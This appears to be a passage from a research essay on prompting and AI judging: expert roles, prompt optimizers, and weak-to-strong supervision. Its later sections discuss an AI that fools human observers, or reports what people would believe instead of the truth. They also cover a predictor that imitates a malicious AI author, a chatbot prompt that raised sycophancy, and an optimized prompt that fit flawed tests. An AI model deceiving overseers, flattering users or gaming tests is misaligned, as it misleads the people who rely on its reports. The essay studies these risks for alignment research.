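The agent concluded that the second wording was too strong and prevented legitimate corrections. In the formula, both instructions should reduce *s*, but telling the model to trust its work may also reduce *c*. This explanation is plausible, although both wordings ask the model to identify a specific error and differ mainly in emphasis.

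However, the evidence is weak. The scores come from 500 validation questions, so the 2.8-point difference between the two prompts amounts to 14 answers. If the scores were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points. Using the same questions for both prompts reduces the noise, but Llama's sampling was partly random, so the same prompt could score differently on a second run. When the agent reran its best prompt for a different task and model, also on 500 questions, the score fell by 4.2 points.

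The comparison is also between the best and worst of 14 prompts. The agent tried 13 changes to the prompt that scored 90.8%, and all of them scored lower, with the "trust" wording lowest. If all 14 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of just 0.8 points, or four questions, the best and worst would typically differ by about 2.8 points.

The previous version of the prompt, which had neither instruction, scored 90.6%. So even if the scores are exact, asking for the specific error gained one correct answer in 500 questions. The finished prompt scored 83.4% on GSM8K's official test, against 81.2% for the original, but it also included a four-step method, a list of common mistakes and the words "You are an expert math tutor", so that result doesn't show what the checking instruction contributed.

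### A harsh critic or a checking procedure

A user can tell the model to be a harsh reviewer or to recompute each step, but none of these studies tests the two instructions separately. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) combines them in one prompt, which calls the model a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic" and then tells it to look for contradictions, check that the answer fits the question and flag only errors it can identify. A gain from this prompt could come from either part.

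Other studies vary the instructions but not the reviewer's identity. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) uses a checklist in a fresh session that covers facts, contradictions and omissions, and it gives the reviewer no identity. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compares a plain review prompt with one that includes explicit cross-checking instructions. It also varies the identity of the manuscript's author, who has high prestige, low prestige or no name.

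The procedure might do better, since a harsh critic may find more errors but also flag more right answers as wrong. For example, a model might have 80 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, and rewriting the flagged drafts might fix half of the wrong ones and spoil half of the right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts flagged | Right drafts flagged | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh critic | 15 | 24 | −4.5 |
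| Recomputes each step | 10 | 4 | +3 |

GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA, after a prompt that presumed there were problems, is consistent with the first row, though that prompt named no critic.

A proper test would compare four prompts: the harsh identity alone, the procedure alone, both, and neither. It would need to include both right and wrong drafts and report how many of each the model changed. If the identity improves only the tone of the critique, adding it to the procedure should not change how many wrong answers the model fixes or how many right ones it spoils.

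## What automatic prompt search selects

People who write prompts by hand usually test wordings that fit their idea of why a prompt works. A program that searches for prompts keeps whichever wording scores best, even if nobody can explain why. If calling a model an expert made it much more accurate, expert identities should be common among the prompts the program keeps.

Most of these programs, or prompt optimizers, use some version of this loop:

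1. A language model proposes some prompts.
2. The program tests each one on questions with known answers.
3. It keeps the prompts with the best scores.
4. A language model edits or combines them to make new candidates, and the loop repeats.

The scoring isn't biased toward any explanation of why a prompt works, but the prompts proposed for testing might be. The model that writes them was probably trained on a lot of prompting advice, so it may suggest "think step by step" because the phrase is famous. A search can show only that a prompt scored higher than the others it tested.

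### The first searches

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, an early optimizer that had a model generate instructions and then selected among them by score. APE's instructions matched or beat those of human annotators on all 24 tasks in one set and on 17 of 21 in another. It also produced a longer version of "Let's think step by step", which adds that the purpose of working "in a step by step way" is to make sure the answer is right.

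In OPRO, the method introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the proposing model sees its previous prompts and their scores, from worst to best, with a few sample questions. It then tries to write a prompt that would score higher. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for PaLM 2-L, a base model. Four different models proposed the prompts in the last four rows.

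| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| APE's phrase | 58.8% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking ... | 74.5% |
| A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach will help us ... | 78.5% |
| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |

None of these prompts names an expert. The top-scoring prompt suggests a calm, careful person, but "Break this down" doesn't suggest any particular kind of person and scored only 0.3 points lower, a difference of about four questions.

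Similar wordings can score very differently. APE's phrase means almost the same as the original and beat it in APE's own tests, but on PaLM 2-L it scored 13 points lower than the original. Of the three views, only the habit view easily explains that gap.

The large gains also came from a base model, which may not attempt an answer unless the prompt calls for one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, reran both methods on two tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, starting from "Let's think step by step". They used four sets of math problems and two proposing models. Of the eight resulting average scores, only two were higher than the starting phrase's, by at most 0.7 points, and the worst was 2.4 points lower.

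### Roles and reasoning in one search

OPRO didn't have to consider roles at all, so the absence of experts from its results says little about them. Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRIG*, made the two kinds of prompt compete directly. They collected 300 system prompts from earlier research and sorted them into nine categories. GPT-4o then wrote more until each category had 1,000 components, most of them one sentence long. These are the four categories that matter most here:

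| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Role | You are a mathematician. |
| Good property | You are a diligent and cutting-edge assistant. |
| Chain of thought | Break the question into subquestions. |
| Behavioral | Before you respond, rephrase the question. |

The other five were style, emotion, scenario, safety and jailbreak (attempts to override a model's rules).

SPRIG builds system prompts from these components with a genetic algorithm. Testing thousands of prompts on 42 benchmarks would take too long, so the researchers trained a small network to predict how well a prompt would score. In each round, the program discards the half of the prompts with the lowest predicted scores. It replaces them mostly by mixing components from two good prompts, and sometimes by adding, deleting, merging or rewording components. It then tests 100 prompts on the benchmarks and uses the results to improve the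 network. The researchers ran 25 rounds for each of three tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B.

Chain-of-thought and behavioral components spread quickly and settled at about two or three per prompt. Roles appeared far less often than expected by chance, and none of the three best prompts contained one. Llama's best prompt just told it, in two different ways, to break the problem into smaller parts. Mistral's told it to understand the problem, make a plan and carry it out, and ended with APE's phrase from 2022.

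The best prompts also worked on questions that the search hadn't used. The scores below are averages over the benchmarks and the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.523 |
| Let's think step by step | 0.597 |
| SPRIG's best system prompt | 0.629 |
| Separately optimized instructions for each task | 0.654 |
| SPRIG's prompt plus optimized task instructions | 0.671 |

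SPRIG gained about 10 points over an empty system prompt, but "Let's think step by step" gives 7 of those points without any search. Math and reasoning tasks improved most and knowledge questions least. Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern for chain of thought in general.

This is the best evidence from prompt search against general-purpose roles, though it doesn't show that roles lower accuracy. When SPRIG combines two prompts, it keeps the result about as long as they were, so it can drop a harmless role to make room for a more useful sentence. The test also favored instructions that suit every task, because one system prompt had to cover arithmetic, humor detection and rumor detection, and no single expert fits all of those. But matching the expert to the task would probably have helped very little, judging by the results of Zheng and colleagues.

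Some identity statements remained in the population, because "good property" components settled at about one per prompt. "You are a diligent assistant" describes who is answering, as "You are a mathematician" does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such sentences do little alone but may support other components. A component can also survive just because it happened to be in a good prompt. For example, Qwen's best prompt includes an instruction to ask clarifying questions, which can't help much on a benchmark where nobody will answer them.

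The gains depended on the model. A prompt found for one model was less helpful to other models of similar size. On larger models from the same three families, the prompts made no significant difference, although combining them with optimized task instructions added 1.6%. Larger models may break problems into parts without being told. The researchers didn't run the search on the larger models, so doing that might find other prompts that help them.

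### Learning from failures

SPRIG chooses from ready-made sentences that could apply to any task. Newer optimizers write instructions to prevent the model from repeating its mistakes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool use and any feedback, such as a program's error message. A second language model reads this record, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set.

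GEPA chooses which prompt to edit from those that did best on at least one task, rather than always editing the one with the best average score, so a prompt that solves an unusual problem can still contribute to later versions. On Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat a common form of reinforcement learning by an average of 6% across six tasks, using as few as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs.

One of the published prompts is for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version adds that the first search used the original question, so repeating it is pointless. It advises looking for a larger topic that the summary only hints at. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole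 region, the model should search for the region. The prompt never describes the model as an expert.

*SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) uses a similar method on five tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrites its own instructions for improving prompts. It then reads 16 examples, about half of them failures, and rewrites the prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2. Average accuracy rose from 71.9% with handwritten prompts to 76.4% with the rewritten ones.

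Those improved instructions show that an optimizer can include a theory of why prompts work. They instruct Gemini never to ask for brief reasoning because "LLMs must generate tokens to compute accurately", which is the computation view. Gemini may have picked up this idea from its training text. The long procedures in SePO's prompts are therefore weaker evidence than the deliberation components that SPRIG's search chose from a pool that also contained 1,000 roles.

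Liu and colleagues' optimizer uses a language model to divide a prompt into parts, such as understanding the problem and carrying out the calculation. It then edits one part at a time, which makes it easier to tell which edit changed the score. Its prompts beat "Let's think step by step" by 2 to 5 points on average across the four math sets.

### What the optimized prompts contain

The table classifies published prompts from these four methods. "Seed" means the content was already in the prompt where the search began. SePO's five tasks are AIME 2025 (mathematics), ARC-AGI-1 (visual grid puzzles), GPQA (science), MBPP (short Python tasks) and Sudoku.

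| Optimized prompt | Identity | General deliberation | Task facts | Warnings about known errors | Format rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRIG, three models | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Factorization, GSM8K | No | Seed, expanded | No | No | No |
| GEPA, second search | No | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SePO, AIME 2025 | Seed, reworded | Seed, expanded | No | Yes | Seed |
| SePO, ARC-AGI-1 | Seed | Seed, expanded | Yes | Yes | Seed |
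| SePO, GPQA | Seed, reworded | Seed, expanded | Yes | Yes | Seed |
| SePO, MBPP | Seed | Seed, expanded | Yes | Yes | Seed, expanded |
| SePO, Sudoku | Seed | Seed, expanded | Seed | Yes | Seed, expanded |

All five of SePO's finished prompts contain an expert identity, but the researchers had put those identities there before the search began. SePO left three of them alone and made small changes to the other two, such as turning "a professional math problem solver" into "an expert, rigorous mathematical problem solver". SePO also instructs Gemini to preserve what already works, so a useless role could easily remain. None of the prompts in the table gained a role that its seed lacked.

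Some other searches have produced prompts with an identity, such as the math tutor in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* and the captain's log in the *Star Trek* prompt, but they did not show that the identity improved accuracy.

Most of the new text in the SePO prompts is much more specific than "be careful". The AIME prompt tells the model not to assume that lengths are whole numbers and to check for off-by-one errors when counting. Each Sudoku puzzle is a string of 16 digits, and the model sometimes miscounts a run of zeros, so the Sudoku prompt tells it to split the string into four rows, join them again and compare the result with the original. Sudoku accuracy rose from 96.95% to 99.90%. A human Sudoku expert would never need this advice, so a model imitating one is unlikely to produce it.

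### Better reasoning or better information

Many of these instructions help by giving the model information it couldn't otherwise have had. GEPA's original search prompt didn't mention that a search had already been run, and the model couldn't reliably have inferred this by reasoning. Huang and colleagues got a similar improvement by moving a missing requirement into the first prompt. The improvement is useful to anyone building such a system, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better.

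Some of the information is about the test rather than the task. The MBPP prompt forbids Python's built-in `max` and `min` functions because badly written tests sometimes replace them and make correct programs crash. It also specifies the names that the hidden tests require for parts of a data structure. Accuracy rose by 5 points, but some of that gain probably came from fitting the tests rather than better programming.

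The GPQA prompt contains advice that is unlikely to have helped. GPQA has no training questions, so the search used science and math questions from MMLU. The finished prompt explains how the variances of two statistical estimators compare, and how to handle questions about why a formula contains a factor of one half. Such advice should rarely matter on GPQA, which covers physics, chemistry and biology. An instruction can therefore end up in a winning prompt without contributing to the prompt's score on the final test.

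The AIME result is the best evidence that the evolved prompt improves reasoning. The prompt adds no facts about the problems, and the seed prompt already included "Think step by step", yet accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.2%. The new instructions tell the model to write out every step, to go back and find the error when an approach fails, and to look for a simpler method when the algebra gets too complicated. The researchers list no reasoning setting for DeepSeek-V3.2, so these instructions may have led it to do some of what a reasoning model does by default.

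But the test has only 30 problems, and the gain equals two of them. Tao and colleagues ran each problem 64 times and averaged over five searches, which removes much of the random variation but doesn't make the problems more representative. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answering and Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting the prompts, the gain on AIME was only 1.4 points.

To see which parts of a prompt matter, Liu and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured accuracy on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points without the part about understanding the problem and by 0.6 without the part about mathematical operations. Neither drop is convincing, because the full prompt beat "Let's think step by step" by only 1 point on this test, and its score varied by about 2 points from one search to the next. If the drops are real, they fit the idea that the model could already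 do the operations and mainly needed help setting up the problem. Nobody ran the same test on the roles in SePO's prompts.

### Prompts that fit the test questions

A search compares many prompts on the same questions, so some score well by luck. Liu and colleagues chose between prompts using 50 questions. If a model's true accuracy on GSM-Hard is 54%, its score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. The optimizer accepted an edit if the model got one more question right, a gain of 2 points.

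Trying more candidates makes this worse. When the optimizer compared four versions of a part at each step, the finished prompt scored 54.8% on new questions. With eight versions, it scored 50.8%, 3 points below the phrase it started from. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger pool contains more prompts that happen to suit the 50 questions. The same problem affects the checking instructions in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*.

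Long lists of corrections can also fit the training questions too closely. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of search on the task of labeling terms in financial documents. The most elaborate search used a team of AI agents to analyze errors, and its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as they added rules for telling similar labels apart. It had the highest accuracy on the training questions but scored 76.5% on new ones, while the simplest search scored 77.5% with a prompt about a quarter as long. The difference is only about four questions, so the extra rules may not have done any harm, but they didn't improve accuracy on new questions. Zhu and colleagues also tested GEPA on this task and two others, where it beat the original prompt by 1.2 to 4 points.

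They then used their method on Ash, a mental health chatbot, to increase the share of users who came back the next day. Over eight rounds, they tested new prompts on real users and usually kept the one with the best result. Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% improvement. But the best result in each round was probably partly lucky, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 13.2%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 23%.

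The published parts of the chatbot's prompt mostly correct its habits. For example, one instruction tells the chatbot not to claim that a user's problem is really about something deeper. If someone complains that their dog keeps peeing on the floor, the chatbot should respond to the problem with the dog.

One candidate prompt made the chatbot's messages shorter and had an acceptable effect on the number of returning users, but it also raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7% to 13.8%. The researchers found this increase, and so rejected the prompt, only because they measured sycophancy separately.

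## Asking a model to judge as a better human judge would

Choosing prompts by how people react to them can favor flattery, as the rejected chatbot prompt shows. Training a model on human judgments carries a similar risk, because the model can score well by learning to predict the judges, including their mistakes. One possible remedy is to ask the model for the answer a better judge would give. The request can change who the judge is or how the judge works.

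### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond by searching for actions that it predicts will lead the security camera to show the diamond in its place. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. To predict the camera image correctly, the AI must have represented the swap somewhere in its calculations, but a person watching the video can't see it.

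The developers could therefore train the model to answer questions about what it has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. But they can supply reliable answers only for simple cases that people understand. From those cases, the model might learn to be a direct translator, which puts its own picture of the vault into human terms. Or it might learn to be a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

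A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. But suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. A direct translator that knows the truth matches 980 of the labels and a human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favors the simulator. When the AI later finds a plan that would fool people into thinking the diamond is safe, the simulator answers that it is safe.

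Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that training usually produces a human simulator.

### A more expert judge or a longer deliberation

Developers could collect labels from a judge who knows more. They could also keep the same judge and provide more time, notes and assistants.

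Christiano's HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH") is the limiting case of deliberation. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each question the person asks it exactly as that person would with the same machine. Suppose each person works for an hour and asks three questions, and the process stops after three levels of helpers. The final answer draws on 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 hours of work, although nobody has worked for more than an hour or become more expert.

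A language model could carry out this process by answering the small questions and then using those answers, or a user could just ask it to state what the process would conclude. The second approach resembles the Professor Smith prompt, which only described deliberation. If the benefit comes from the intermediate results, only naming the process won't provide it.

Christiano and colleagues consider both kinds of improvement and find a way each could fail. To get a better-informed judge, they suggest that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. This person might exploit one of a hundred software flaws that an observer might not think to check. But the model could learn to simulate an observer who checks all hundred. It would then match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

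To improve deliberation, they imagine AI assistants that help people learn about the world. But training a network to predict something may be much cheaper than training one to explain it. For example, a future system that predicts how proteins fold might cost far less than one that can also explain to a biologist why they fold that way. The vault AI could then have information that its judges can't learn within the same budget, and the model could simulate the best-informed judge that the budget allows.

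Both improvements reduce the number of questions a human simulator would get wrong. But they don't push the model to become a direct translator, because it can still match every label by predicting the improved judge.

### Asking for better work than any person has done

A user might try to avoid the limits of real judges by describing one who is wiser than anyone alive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what a pure predictor of text would do given that request.

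They doubt that a capable model simulates only one writer. What people write depends on their surroundings, including events and other people, so a good predictor has to represent much more than the author. It probably represents the author's immediate surroundings in the most detail and distant parts of the world only roughly. On this account, a prompt is evidence about the whole situation that produced the text, and the model may attribute an impressive text to causes the user didn't intend.

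In one example, Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there is no single solution, which is how a real article with that title might begin. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, the research center that published the vault example, the model wrote in the introduction that a full solution would follow. As they point out, this doesn't show that the model was making its best attempt at a solution. It may only have predicted how a report of a successful solution would read. Similarly, a model asked for a wise judge's verdict may produce one that only sounds wise.

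The more serious problem is that the most likely author of superhuman work may be an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. The same can happen with writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write 99% of the texts on a subject and AI systems write 1%, and that one in 10,000 human texts and one in ten AI texts reach a certain standard. Out of a million texts, 99 human ones and 1,000 AI ones would reach it. Given only that a text meets the standard, a predictor should assign about 91% probability to an AI author.

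Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous, even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, because the predicted AI might have harmful goals. They compare the predictor to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because the researcher is trying to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do.

They therefore recommend asking only for work that some group of very capable people could produce under ideal conditions in, say, five years. They also suggest making requests gradually more ambitious and stopping when the results no longer improve, because going further adds risk without adding ability.

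Deliberation doesn't avoid this problem. Hubinger and colleagues think that "think step by step" both suggests a good reasoner and gives the model more computation. As AI systems become better reasoners than people, a prompt that suggests a good reasoner will increasingly suggest an AI. Training a model on the results of an HCH-like process has a similar drawback, since the model would learn from AI-written text.

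The argument applies most directly to base models. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model is still a predictor in this sense after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A modern assistant also already answers as an AI, so a request for superhuman judgment may change which AI it infers as the author, rather than change the author from a human to an AI. Nobody can tell from the request's wording alone which author the model will infer.

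### Whether strong models copy a weak supervisor's mistakes

The human simulator problem is hard to test directly because it matters most where people can't check the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small model in place of the human judge. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

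Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student recovers half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but they usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred. That task is the closest to training on human judgments, and its "correct" answers were themselves human preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would therefore have been better at predicting human preferences, but not necessarily a better judge than people are.

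The researchers also checked whether the students copied their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that copies none of its errors can agree with it on at most 70% of questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had copied some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

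Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, reduced copying further. This raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

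These results may overstate how well a model would do with human supervisors. A large language model has read so much human writing that it may easily predict human mistakes, but its earlier training did not specifically teach it the mistakes of small models. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's label in each question as someone's opinion, which made it trivial to copy. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the extra confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although results varied widely between tasks.

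The type of errors therefore matters as well as their number. In another experiment, the researchers flipped correct labels at random to match a weak model's error rate. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels, because they couldn't predict which labels were wrong.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this point mathematically for students with several supervisors. It shows that the best supervisor depends on which errors the student inherits, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time but always overrates answers full of jargon, while a layperson is right 80% of the time and makes random mistakes. With enough examples, a student trained by the expert could learn the taste for jargon and stay near 90%, while one trained by the layperson could approach 100% because the random mistakes would average out.

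So a more expert judge isn't always a better teacher. Longer deliberation might also help less than expected if it mostly removes careless slips that the student would have averaged out anyway. It would help more if it corrected mistakes that the judges consistently make.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three reasons from earlier theory why a student doesn't copy all its teacher's errors: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or its training stops before it has absorbed them all. If early stopping is the reason, longer training on the same judges could lead the student to copy more of their errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the strong model too much on weak supervision.

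### Expert judges and scoring rubrics

Many developers use language models as judges. They can tell the model that it is an expert or give it a rubric, which is a list of specific points to check.

With a good rubric, models can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *PRBench* (2025), models and experts checked responses to 101 professional tasks against criteria that experts had written. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

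| Judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Another expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

*LexRubric* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended legal tasks. Its judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589.

Agreement can be lower when the judge has to give an overall verdict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the model judge that agreed best with the experts' majority preference had a kappa of 0.44. The tasks and models differ from those in the rubric studies, so this is only weak evidence that checking specific points works better. When experts failed a response on a rubric item, the model judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also failed responses that the experts had passed.

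Besides giving the model a procedure, a rubric written by an expert gives it some of the expert's knowledge, because the expert has already decided which points matter. This is a likely reason a rubric would help more than the words "You are an expert", which contain none of that knowledge.

A model can judge poorly even when it has good information. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. It had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it scored every answer higher than the human committee did and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might use the analysis better.

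These comparisons don't vary the judge's identity, so they can't show whether an expert persona adds anything to a rubric. Results on question answering give little reason to expect a large benefit. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, for example, a generic expert role made answers deeper but left their rated accuracy unchanged.

Agreement with experts is also the measure on which a human simulator does best. A model would lose points for noticing an error that every expert had missed. To show that a model judges better than the experts, researchers need cases where they can establish the truth without relying on expert judgment, such as by running a program or planting a known error.

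### Simulating a particular person

Asking a model for a particular wise judge's verdict assumes that it can predict how that judge would differ from other people. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this ability with survey questions. They split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If the average is 60 and someone answers 80, the deviation is +20. A model that always predicts 60 can look fairly accurate without any information about the person.

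The table shows how much of the variation in these deviations GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for, across 133 questions and 1,728 people.

| Description of the person | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 2.19% |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |

A richer description helped, but almost all of the variation remained. Chain-of-thought instructions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro all failed to beat the 4.44%. In all four of the study's datasets, the average answer of other people predicted an individual's answers more accurately than the model did.

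The unpredicted part isn't mostly noise. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

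The model may lack the relevant information or fail to use what it has. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same personal records, and it explained 9.00% of the variation in the first dataset, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 did. But the regression could also learn from other people's answers to the same question, which the model didn't have. Written reasoning can't supply a missing fact about someone's tastes, which may be why the chain-of-thought instructions didn't help.

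Fine-tuning on human answers made the question-specific predictions worse. The share of all variation they recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71% in one comparison and from 5.67% to 0.52% in another. In the first comparison, the fine-tuned model's answers varied almost as much as people's answers, but the model assigned the differences to the wrong people.

These surveys cover ordinary people, so they don't measure how well a model predicts expert judges. They do suggest that describing a wise judge to a model may produce roughly a typical person's verdict, adjusted slightly to fit the description. Human simulation could still do harm, because a model can copy the mistakes most judges share even if it can't tell one judge from another.

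### From prompts to training

A prompt can show that a trained model has an ability, but not what training on human judgments taught it to aim for. Suppose an instruction to check each step raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% on cases with known answers. The gain could come from a direct translator using the extra steps to work out the truth, or from a human simulator using them to predict a more careful judge. The two would give different answers where even the careful judge is wrong, but ordinary tests rarely include such cases because people wrote the answer keys. The model's written reasoning may not show which one it is, since it can leave out what led to the answer.

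Prompting and training can also produce different results from the same labels. Burns and colleagues put a few examples with a weak supervisor's labels in the prompt instead of training the model on them. For the largest models, this worked about as well as ordinary training on weak labels, or better. Training with the extra confidence term, which changes what training rewards, still generally did best.

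The problem is smaller where a program can check the answer, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the model then gains nothing by predicting what a human judge would say. Developers rely more on human judgment for tasks such as legal advice or research proposals, where the judges may share mistakes that nobody has noticed.

An experiment could compare the two improvements using judges with a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Researchers would train three copies of a model: one on quick verdicts from ordinary judges, one on quick verdicts from experts, and one on slow verdicts from the same ordinary judges with notes and assistants. They would then count how often each copy prefers a longer but worse answer, with and without a prompt to judge as an expert or check each step. If a prompt reduced the bias in a copy trained only on biased labels,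 that copy would have kept some ability to judge correctly. If only better labels reduced the bias, prompting would be a poor substitute for improving the judges.
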